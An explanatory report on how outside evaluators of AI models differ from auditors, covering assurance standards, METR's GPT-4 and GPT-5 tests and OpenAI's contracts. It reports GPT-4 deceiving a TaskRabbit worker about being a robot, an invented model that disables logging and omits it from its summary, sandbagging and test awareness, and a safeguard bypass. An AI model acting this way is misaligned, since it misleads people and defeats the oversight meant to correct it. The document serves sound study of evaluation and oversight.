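# What outside evaluators of AI models do, and how that differs from an audit

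## Evaluators, auditors and the power to stop a release

A third-party evaluator of AI is an organisation outside the company that developed a model, such as METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. It tests the model or examines the developer's own evidence that the model is safe. Developers began to invite such evaluators around the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting them work inside the company. These organisations are not auditors, though people often call them that, and METR itself has said that its early tests were not audits. The developer decides whether to release a model, whatever the evaluator finds, though many people assume that the evaluator must approve it first.

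Older industries separated these jobs long ago. Accountants distinguish an audit from advice and from a list of findings, and governments keep the power to forbid a sale separate from all three. Their terms apply fairly well to AI, and the cases where they don't fit are also informative.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "verification" and "evaluation" specifically for AI. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it, so its definitions have some standing among evaluators. In the paper, "verification" means checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. "Evaluation" is broader and covers any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. A test of whether a model can write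 working malware is an evaluation, and so is a study of a company's security practices.

An audit draws on both, but Brundage and colleagues describe it as also providing assurance that an organisation's information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. To do this, a qualified party systematically examines the organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much assurance an audit provides.

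The general definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and is reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' page *Audit*. It describes a "systematic, independent and documented process" in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far the audited object meets the audit criteria. Nobody responsible for that object may carry out the audit.

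AI testing often lacks the criteria that an audit needs. For example, an evaluator might measure that a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, but an auditor can't judge whether that result is acceptable until someone sets a threshold.

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) also sorts audits by who carries them out. A first-party audit is internal. A second-party audit is carried out from outside by a customer or someone else with an interest in the organisation. Third-party audits include certification and audits required by statutes or regulators. "External" is therefore a broader term than "third-party". For example, a bank that inspects an AI developer before signing a contract with it is external to the developer but is looking after its own interests.

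The criteria can come from a published standard, the law, or the organisation's own policies. An auditor could therefore examine an AI developer against its own safety policy. A favourable conclusion would mean that the company had followed its rules, but not that the rules were strict enough.

### How an assurance engagement works

Accountants have thought hardest about what an outsider should deliver at the end. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for auditors, treats an audit as one type of "assurance engagement". Its International Framework for Assurance Engagements describes these engagements. The framework appears in the same handbook volume as the IAASB's *A Framework for Audit Quality* (2021), and the board kept it in its *2025 Handbook* (2025).

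Every such engagement has five parts, and a company's annual accounts show them all.

1. There are three parties. The practitioner is the audit firm, the responsible party is the company's management, and the intended users are people such as shareholders and lenders. Management may be one of the users but never the only one.
2. There is a subject matter, here the company's financial position and performance.
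3. There are criteria, here the accounting rules.
4. There is evidence. The firm inspects documents, repeats calculations and confirms facts with outsiders.
5. There is a written report with a clearly expressed conclusion.

The IAASB sets strict requirements for the third part, the criteria. They must be relevant, complete, neutral and understandable. They must also be reliable, meaning that different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Vague expectations and one person's experience do not qualify. "The model should be safe" is therefore not a criterion, but "the model should disable monitoring in fewer than 1% of runs of a specified test" might be one if the test is sound.

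In many engagements, the company makes a statement and the practitioner checks it, which the IAASB calls attestation. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring. In an attestation, a clean conclusion means that the company's statement is free of material error, even if it reports bad news. For example, an auditor may give a clean opinion on the accounts of a firm that is losing money.

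Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then state their conclusion positively, for instance "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects", with a named law. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept more risk, and report only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material failure. That conclusion could rest on little more than a set of interviews and some comparison of figures, though to a layperson it may sound the same as reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance is not certain, because auditors sample and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

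A practitioner who finds a material misstatement gives a qualified conclusion, or an adverse one if the problem is pervasive. A practitioner who could not get the necessary evidence may qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or leave the engagement. The IAASB does not permit a clean conclusion when a party to the engagement has withheld evidence that the practitioner needed. This rule would be demanding to apply to AI, where the developer usually decides what an outsider may see.

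Accountants sometimes report results without drawing a conclusion from them. The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) governs this work, which is called "agreed-upon procedures". The practitioner and the client agree on a list of steps, and the practitioner performs them and reports the factual results. For example, a practitioner might count how many of fifty planned safety tests have a dated result on file, and report that 43 do. Readers decide for themselves whether 43 is enough. The IAASB states explicitly that this is neither an audit nor any other form of assurance. A table of a model's test scores, with no threshold or verdict, is much like such a report.

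In consulting, the consultant and the client agree on the scope, and the consultant provides analysis and recommendations, generally for the client's use alone. A research collaboration between an evaluator and an AI developer produces findings, as agreed-upon procedures do, and advice, as consulting does. The developer has no duty to act on either. The collaboration may also result in a public paper, which consulting rarely does.

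The IAASB expects practitioners not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports on other kinds of work. A practitioner who learns that someone is misusing their name must require that party to stop. These expectations apply only to people who work under the board's standards, so a developer that describes an outside test of its model as an audit does not violate them.

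### Why an auditor may not also be the adviser

An evaluator that helps a developer to improve its safeguards is doing useful work. In financial auditing the same combination is largely illegal. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also sold it consulting, the U.S. Congress, in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, made it unlawful for a firm to audit a listed company and at the same time sell it certain other services. Section 201 covers:

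- bookkeeping
- the design of financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- outsourced internal audit
- management functions and human resources
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit
- anything else that the board overseeing auditors prohibits by regulation

An audit firm may still sell its client services the ban doesn't cover, including tax work, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. Congress waived this approval for small amounts that meet certain conditions. A firm that sells its client a banned service may not issue the audit report.

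The reasons behind the ban apply well beyond accounting. When the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed its rules on auditor independence, it named four situations in which an accountant is not independent, and it kept them as the guide to its general standard. The accountant has an interest that is shared with the client or conflicts with the client's, audits their own work, acts as the client's manager or employee, or acts as the client's advocate. The second situation is the difficult one for AI evaluators. An evaluator that recommends a monitoring system and later reports on it is assessing its own advice. The report may be honest, but an accountant in that position could not sign an audit opinion.

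An auditor's independence also depends on who hires it. Under section 301, an audit committee of the company's board chooses the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. Committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The partner who leads the audit must give up that role after five years.

Still, the company being audited pays the auditor. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, two SEC commissioners, Lee and Crenshaw, objected that audit clients "hire and pay their own watchdogs", and they quoted the law professor Lynn Stout's remark that people who choose their own watchdog will not pick the toughest one. The IAASB concedes that when management holds down the fee, the audit team may come under pressure to test less. After a century and several scandals, financial auditing has contained this conflict of interest but not removed it, so it would be unfair to require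 AI evaluators to be free of it.

### Opinions and vetoes

Even an auditor with every protection that Congress devised cannot order the company to do anything. The most the auditor can do is issue an adverse opinion, which is a published statement that the accounts are materially wrong, and resign. An adverse opinion can hurt a company badly, but only through the decisions of others, under laws or contracts that give the opinion its weight. Lenders may call in a loan if the contract requires a clean opinion, investors may sell, and the SEC generally does not accept accounts with an adverse opinion as meeting its filing requirements.

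The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, both examines new drugs and has the statutory power to block their sale. A company may not market a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it. The company runs the trials and submits the results for the agency's reviewers to examine. The agency can refuse approval, ask for further trials, or withdraw an approval later.

The EU's notified body falls between the two. It is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state designates to check certain products before sale. A manufacturer of a higher-risk medical device needs a notified body's certificate before it can put the device on the EU market. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays it, much as a company pays its auditor. A notified body can block a sale only where the law requires its certificate, so it has no say over most devices in the lowest risk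 class, for which manufacturers declare conformity on their own responsibility.

These cases show that independence and the power to stop a release are separate properties. A notified body can block a product even though its client pays it, while an independent critic who takes no money may be unable to block anything. A contract can also create this power. A customer's contract may let it refuse delivery until the product passes an outside test, and a developer could in principle sign an agreement that gives an evaluator a veto.

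Brundage and colleagues say the auditing they advocate would complement regulation, not replace it, and would need standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply with them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent verification organisation (IVO) as a licensed expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria. The licence does not in itself give an IVO a veto over a release. Whether a developer must use an IVO, or must wait for its assessment, depends on the particular law.

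### Six questions for any arrangement

Because the names are so unreliable, it is safer to take an arrangement apart. Six questions cover most of what matters.

1. Who chooses the outsider, and who pays? A developer that can replace its evaluator next year has influence over this year's report, even if nobody mentions it.
2. Who sets the scope? An accurate test of the wrong thing can mislead. Scope includes the version of the model: Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version should not carry over to an updated one without a fresh review.
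3. What can the outsider see? Access may stop at the product that any customer can use, or extend to internal records, interviews with staff and the workings of the model. Time belongs here too, since an evaluator with a few days cannot use all the access it has on paper.
4. What criteria apply? They may come from a law, a published standard or the developer's own policy, and sometimes there are none.
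5. Who may publish? The evaluator may be free to do so, may need the developer's consent, or may have to accept redactions. A reader who sees only favourable reports cannot tell whether unfavourable ones exist.
6. What follows from a bad finding? The answer might be a private conversation, a public adverse opinion, a breach of contract or a prohibition on sale.

For frontier AI, the answers have mostly favoured the developer. Kalkar and colleagues observe that because companies control the data and access, they also largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. They attribute this to the companies' position, an explanation that doesn't require bad faith. Evaluators have little bargaining power when they depend on a company's invitation.

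### One result, three outsiders

In an invented example, a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The developer states in its draft system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, that the model meets the company's safety policy. The policy bars the release of any model that disables monitoring in more than 1% of runs of a specified test. An outside team runs the test 200 times. In 14 runs, or 7%, the model switches off a logging tool it was instructed to leave alone, then omits this from its summary.

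In the first case, the team is a research collaborator. It shows the developer the 14 transcripts, explains what it thinks went wrong, and recommends a delay. The developer may retrain the model, dispute the test as unrealistic, or release the model on schedule anyway. If the publication terms that the two sides signed beforehand allow it, the team can publish the 7% figure and let others decide how to respond. If they don't, it can protest in private and decline to work with the developer again. In every one of these outcomes, the developer could truthfully write in the system card that the team "tested the model before release".

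An auditor with the same transcripts has the narrower job of assessing the developer's statement that the model meets the policy, with the policy as the criterion. The auditor checks that the test ran properly, looks for further evidence, and asks the developer for an explanation. If the developer stands by its statement, the auditor gives an adverse conclusion, and the intended users learn that the claim is false. If the developer withholds logs that would settle the matter, the auditor cannot give a clean conclusion.

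Alternatively, the developer can rewrite the statement to admit that the model fails the 1% limit. The auditor may then give a clean opinion on the corrected statement, even though the model is no better than before. The auditor cannot stop the release in any of these cases, but a customer whose contract requires compliance with the policy might cancel, and a regulator might take an interest.

In a country where the law forbids public sale of such a model without a licence, a licensing body that receives the finding can refuse the licence, or require changes and a new test. The developer may appeal, but in the meantime it cannot lawfully sell the model there. The body's decision takes effect without the developer's agreement or any publicity, but the body needs a law that covers the case. If the law applies only to public sale, the developer's staff can go on using the unlicensed model at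 work.

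## 2023 and 2024: The first outside tests of GPT-4 and Claude, and why METR said they were not audits

METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the team. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the team tested whether the model could copy itself onto new servers and earn the money to keep running there. It also tested Anthropic's Claude. By 2024 some people thought of METR as an auditor, and METR published a statement saying it had not audited either model.

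### How ARC tested GPT-4

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It looked for knowledge of chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, education, law and several other fields, and it gave ARC early access as part of the same effort. OpenAI chose these outsiders itself and acknowledged that its selection had introduced biases. Participants typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the recruiting probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about.

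ARC tested GPT-4 for power-seeking, which the team narrowed to whether the model could replicate autonomously and acquire resources. Barnes explained the choice in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023. She said that most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide when to use them, and that a power-seeking model that runs without a person is much less limited. By then her team's threshold for danger was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted. The threshold was deliberately cautious, since it ignored the chance that people would notice the copies and shut them down.

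The team chose tasks by thinking about the easiest way an AI might take over and picking out the hardest steps. It then gave the model one of these steps, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself, and watched how it failed. If a slightly different tool might have got the model past that point, the team supplied the tool and tried again.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which also forms part of the technical report, describes the set-up. ARC placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that ran the code the model wrote, let it reason step by step in text, and allowed it to delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included:

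- conducting a phishing attack on a particular person
- installing an open-source language model on a fresh server
- drawing up a sensible overall plan that took account of the main weaknesses in its own situation
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people through services such as TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs

The team had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person acted as the browser. When the model wrote an instruction to click on something, the person clicked on it. Barnes didn't expect this to affect the conclusions much, because other people were already building real browsing tools.

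People also helped the model more directly, sometimes by choosing the most promising of several options it had produced, or by correcting a particular kind of mistake, such as an invented fact. The team wanted an upper bound on what the model could do. If the model succeeded after a correction, a little more training might have fixed the mistake too, but if it still failed, the problem lay deeper in its reasoning.

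The best-known episode involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get one solved, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had provided the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker, but the model came up with the excuse.

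ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. They made things up, and their more complex plans often went off course. Barnes was impressed by how quickly the model understood a complicated arrangement of servers and tools that she had trouble explaining to people. On the phishing task, it identified what a campaign involved but did things in the wrong order. It would send the email before building the website that the email linked to.

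Barnes gave no separate results for Claude in the interview.

### Why the result was weak evidence

ARC had early access to several versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them (train them further on examples of a particular task). Barnes considered fine-tuning very important because developers train models to refuse some requests or to say they can't do things, whether or not they can. The manual corrections partly substituted for fine-tuning.

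ARC also never had access to the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI said the final model had improved in some of the areas that had limited the earlier ones. For example, it could work with longer texts and was better at solving problems.

If an early version with no special training had managed to replicate itself, the released version probably could have too. A failure was less informative, because a stronger model with the right training might still have succeeded.

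OpenAI acknowledged this in the system card it published when it launched GPT-4. It wrote that ARC would need to run experiments on the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, "before a reliable judgement" of the model's risky emergent capabilities was possible. By its own account, OpenAI released GPT-4 before anyone could reliably judge the risk it had asked ARC to assess.

The outside testing had some influence on the product. OpenAI said that evaluations with experts in various fields helped it decide which automatic tests to build and see which safeguards worked best. It used what it learned to retrain the model and improve its systems for detecting misuse. The testers acted roughly as advisers, and OpenAI made the decision to launch.

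Even so, the *Asterisk* interviewer assumed that an evaluator might tell a developer, "No, you can't release this", and asked how Barnes would decide when to do so. Barnes replied that her team was still working this out as it drafted standards. She hoped for much more than the team had. She thought developers should have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, as well as before releasing one, because use by a developer's own staff or early customers could be almost as risky as a public launch. She also wanted the auditor to have a budget for improving the model with extra tools before testing it.

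### What METR said in 2024

METR had published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* by the end of May 2024. In it, METR described the GPT-4 and Claude tests as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and explained why they had not provided "meaningful oversight".

METR did all the work under non-disclosure agreements. Even if it had discovered something alarming, it would have needed the developer's consent to tell anyone outside the company. The public learned the GPT-4 result because OpenAI chose to include it in the system card.

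METR also had no responsibility to disclose anything, which matters as much as the missing right. An auditor must report serious problems, so people can draw conclusions from a clean report, but they could have drawn none from METR's silence. The developer was also the only reader entitled to the findings in these pilots, which would disqualify the pilots as assurance engagements.

Evaluators also hold material back. The evaluation team later published a report on its tests, but left out complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of what its AI agents did well and badly. It explained in *managing risks of our own work* that such details could make it easier for others to develop dangerous capabilities. It had some reason to worry, because the creator of Auto-GPT, an early tool that lets a language model pursue a task by itself, had said that the description of ARC's tests in the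 GPT-4 system card inspired him.

METR also said the tests were not audits because nobody formally expected the results to inform decisions about release. Laws and contracts attach consequences to an auditor's opinion, but none attached any to ARC's tests. OpenAI might well have delayed GPT-4 if the model had managed to replicate itself, but the company had not committed to doing so.

Finally, METR said that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and it quoted OpenAI's statement that the testing was done without the final version of the model and without fine-tuning. METR was therefore saying that the work fell short even as a test, as well as not being an audit. Access was still a problem in July 2026, when Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some testers were getting days with a model instead of weeks.

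According to the statement, the companies had also given METR computing credits to support its research and some kinds of non-public access. METR therefore depended on developers for both the models and some of the means to test them. This would not by itself rule out an audit, since company auditors also depend on the companies they audit.

METR could also have listed the lack of agreed criteria as a reason its tests were not audits, since Barnes's team was still drafting a standard three months after GPT-4's release.

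### Tests for others to run

METR said that its top priority was to develop the science of evaluations, and that it didn't need to be an auditor to succeed at this. It wanted to write protocols that a government, a developer's internal team, another outside organisation or METR itself could use.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, a later model, show how this could work. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI gave the model some machine learning engineering tasks from METR, and that it failed all ten trials. OpenAI also tested the model for "autonomous replication and adaptation", much the same ability that ARC had tested for in GPT-4. The model completed some of the steps but failed the full tasks in all 100 trials.

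This way, developers can run a test on far more models than METR could examine itself. But each developer then reports its own score. The tasks may be better because METR wrote them, but readers still have to trust that OpenAI ran them properly and gave the model a fair chance to succeed.

METR was interested in taking on a larger role by conducting third-party evaluations, and might hire and raise money to do so. It was already talking to AI companies about possible arrangements, and said it would be happy to see other organisations enter the field.

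### The dispute over Anthropic's safety policy

In October 2024 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have in place as its models become more capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, criticised the new version in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He observed that Anthropic had moved from promising particular safeguards towards arguing, when the time came, that its safeguards were good enough. He accepted that it is hard to specify the right measures in advance, but thought the new approach made it very important who judged Anthropic's argument. Under the policy, that was mainly its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. He wrote that "strong third-party auditing" would have been more ambitious. He also thought it weak that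 the policy only asked staff to take account of external evaluations "when available".

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, replied that he knew of no third party that could currently perform such an audit, and cited METR's statement as evidence. He said that Anthropic had committed to seeking comments from outside experts on its reports about capabilities and safeguards, and that it was funding new evaluators. He considered a third-party audit "a fabricated option" for the time being and did not think its absence showed a lack of ambition.

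Stein-Perlman thought Hatfield-Dodds had misread the statement. METR had said it was keen to try, and the obstacles it described were confidentiality and poor access. He thought Anthropic could remove both by sharing its models before release, giving METR better access and letting it publish its findings, though he admitted he didn't know whether this would turn out well. He added that an audit could look at a company's security as well as its models. He also credited Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, with writing that the most urgent safety need Anthropic could not meet directly was for respected outside organisations able to judge such questions.

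METR replied to Hatfield-Dodds and conceded part of his point. It was short of staff and could not promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, which it agreed was annoying for them. It also didn't want to discourage possible competitors by appearing to have the work covered.

METR also worried that it might accidentally "safety-wash" the companies, meaning that its name would reassure people when it had done little to justify this. It wrote its statement partly to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would raise the alarm if it saw anything really concerning. Someone who believed this would have taken METR's silence as good news, even though METR was not free to speak.

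But METR thought it was limited more by developers' willingness to share access and information than by its own capacity. This was especially true of work that needed few staff, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or testing protocol, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing an employee inside a company to observe how it worked. METR said it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic would love more outside oversight but could find nobody useful to provide it. METR expected that if it ever had a formal relationship with a developer and could not run some of the tests, both sides would want to explain that the gap was METR's fault.

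Both organisations had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic was defending its policy and METR wanted more access. METR had the better argument about what was holding back outside scrutiny in general. Hatfield-Dodds was probably right that no organisation was ready to audit Anthropic in the full sense, and METR did not claim otherwise. But that doesn't explain why developers weren't making more use of simpler kinds of scrutiny, such as letting an outsider read a draft protocol, which doesn't require a fully staffed audit firm.

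Unclear policy wording was a further obstacle, though neither side stressed it. Elsewhere in the same thread, Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of describing a threshold in its earlier policy as a mere warning line. He thought the policy meant that a model crossed the threshold if it passed half of a listed set of tasks. Another participant thought the listed tasks were only examples of a broader class, and called the wording confusing. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation. If careful readers disagree this much about a threshold, two auditors might examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic could have solved this by writing a clearer policy, but not by giving evaluators more access.

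### The conditions still unmet

In its statement, METR called for outside evaluators to have "formal arrangements and access commitments", so they could test new models before developers scaled them up or released them. In May 2024 METR had no such arrangement with any company, so a developer could offer access for one model and withhold it for the next. In October METR was still discussing a formal relationship as a hypothetical.

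METR had also said that its plans would depend on whether governments required developers to grant access, and whether governments preferred to work with outside organisations or test models themselves. Governments were already doing some testing. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes joint tests that the US and UK AI safety institutes ran before Anthropic released the model in October 2024.

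METR listed several other factors, including whether it could hire enough skilled people without taking them away from its research, how well governments and other evaluators ran the tests, and what expertise good testing required. Its reply to Hatfield-Dodds shows that it was still short of staff in October 2024. By the end of October 2025, METR had done some work of the less labour-intensive kind it proposed in that reply, publishing a review of an Anthropic risk report and a summary of its advice to OpenAI on how to test an open-weight model.

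## 2025: What evaluators were given under contract before a release

METR reported on at least five OpenAI launches in 2025, and OpenAI reviewed its text before publication for at least three of them. By then, several organisations were doing this work. OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) explains how the company arranges outside testing and includes excerpts from its contracts.

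OpenAI uses outsiders in three ways. In an independent evaluation, a team applies its own methods to a model and reaches its own conclusion on a question such as how well the model can hack. In a methodology review, outsiders criticise tests that OpenAI ran, without repeating them. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and fill in surveys. Before releasing GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios of their own design. The experts scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice.

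All of this supplements the developer's own testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes risk assessment as the job of a company's internal teams. It says that, "where appropriate", outsiders may then confirm the teams' claims, add some independence or supply missing expertise.

### From agreement to system card

An independent evaluation typically has eight steps.

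1. The two sides make an agreement. They settle what the evaluator will look for, and the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement.
2. The developer provides access to the model, usually through an API, a connection that lets the evaluator's programs send requests and receive answers. By default, OpenAI offers a version intended for the public. If a test requires more, it may add a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one. It may also let the evaluator read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.
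3. The evaluator designs its tests or adapts old ones. Many evaluations used to treat a model as a chatbot and simply ask it questions, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recalls. To test a model that acts by itself, the evaluator also needs a harness, the software through which the model runs code and uses tools. A poor harness can make a strong model look weak.
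4. The evaluator runs the tests, often several times for each task, and reads transcripts to find out why the model failed. If the test software crashed, the model may well be capable of the task.
5. The evaluator drafts a report.
6. The developer reviews the draft. OpenAI looks for confidential material and factual errors, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish.
7. The evaluator publishes the report, often on the day of the launch.
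8. The developer includes a summary in the system card.

The developer can prepare the launch while all this is going on, and none of the steps requires it to wait for the result.

### Payment and free access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. It may pay them in money or subsidise their use of its models, and it says no payment depends on the result.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI counts subsidised use as compensation, so by its definition METR receives some compensation.

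METR otherwise depends on donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. An evaluator with that much money can risk displeasing a developer, but it still can't test an unreleased model without the developer's help. METR lists 15 reports on its model evaluations, and it did the work for 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR evaluated without the companies' involvement.

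### What the contracts kept confidential

The excerpts that OpenAI published appear to come from more than one agreement, and the company calls them illustrative. Between them, they make the following confidential:

- whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research
- the work that the evaluator produces under the contract
- the terms of the contract
- any model, or version of a model, that OpenAI has not released to the public, and everything that it outputs

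The third item means that an evaluator needed permission to show anyone its contract. The public knows these terms because OpenAI chose to publish them.

The duty of confidentiality does not cover information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it lawfully got from someone else. Under one of the excerpts, the duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to keep the disclosure narrow and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

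The evaluator keeps the right to use its work in non-commercial research and publications, but it may not reveal confidential information without OpenAI's prior written consent, and it must submit every publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI describes this review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval.

A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the time the evaluator wants to publish, so a launch makes results easier to share only if they are about the released version. Suppose an evaluator finds in July that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI retrains the model and releases the new version in August. The evaluator would still need written permission to disclose the July result. OpenAI has ordinary commercial reasons for this rule, since unreleased versions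 may reveal how it trains its models. But the public then doesn't learn about failures that OpenAI fixed, or thinks it fixed.

Evaluators therefore still needed the developer's consent to reveal an alarming result, just as METR had needed OpenAI's when it tested GPT-4. The situation had improved by 2025 because OpenAI regularly consented and the reports came out.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises the work. METR assessed gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, for three dangers. The model might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It might mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work. Or it might copy itself and survive outside its developer's control, as ARC had tried to get GPT-4 to do.

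METR tentatively concluded that all three were unlikely. It added that they would probably remain unlikely after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5.

The main measurement behind this was the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a plausible range of 65 minutes to 4.5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for o3. METR also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and that METR was confident were beyond the model's ability.

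A low score would mean little if the model were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on tests. METR could read the model's reasoning in some of the assessments, and it used another AI model to search 789 runs for signs of sandbagging, but found no clear evidence. People who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test and changed its approach. Once it correctly named the METR task it was working on. METR acknowledged that it had taken no rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could have faked the results, but it did not think GPT-5 was that capable.

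Some of what METR needed to know was not visible in any test, so it asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions. OpenAI's answers came to this:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model.
- It had put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The abilities METR measured fitted the trend for the amount of computing used in training.
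- OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August calls this an "assurance checklist" and says it raised METR's confidence that the measurements were not misleading. The checklist improved on the GPT-4 tests, because an evaluator with only API access cannot discover that the developer has a better tool in-house. But the answers were OpenAI's assertions about itself. An auditor would have wanted to see training records or interview the staff who made them, and the system card mentions no such check. Written answers are still useful, because a specific statement that proved false would embarrass OpenAI more than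 silence would.

METR also pointed out that these dangers could arise from use inside OpenAI or from theft of the model, so the best time to act on any serious risk it found would have passed before it received access. It therefore cared whether its conclusions would also hold for somewhat stronger models.

OpenAI reviewed METR's full report before publication. METR (2025) later said it had not changed the report's conclusions as a result. In November, METR relied on those conclusions again when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged that model a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

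METR's findings gave OpenAI no reason to delay GPT-5. Another team, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, spent 80 hours over one week trying to get past the safeguards against misuse in biology. It found several partial weaknesses and a possible way around the whole monitoring system, though the answers it got that way were much worse. OpenAI reported in the system card that it was working on some of the weaknesses and would strengthen the system after deployment. It described the weaknesses it had not addressed as remaining risks, and released the model.

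### Advice on gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, and the developer can't take it back, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious person could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. To find out, its researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web access, and separately on hacking challenges, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

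OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. It asked METR and others to review the method, arguing that few organisations outside the big AI companies could run such large experiments. This was reasonable, but it meant the outsiders could only assess results that OpenAI had produced.

The reviewers received an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They then met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI told them to recommend only changes that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the training or add tests, and could be made within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also did not ask METR about better-resourced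 actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

METR made 17 recommendations. Seven were about ways to draw out the model's full abilities, six were for further tests, three were requests for information, and one was for a safeguard. They went to the researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that makes recommendations on releases.

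Several of METR's requests concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on every one of the four biology tests except this one, so the "High" classification might depend on it. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was sound. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, fixed it and ran all the models again. METR also wanted the training data to resemble the test more closely, so OpenAI added laboratory protocols in which o3 had inserted errors.

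Three other urgent requests were about what the results meant:

- METR asked OpenAI to specify the computing power, skill and data that it assumed an attacker would have. OpenAI did so in the published study.
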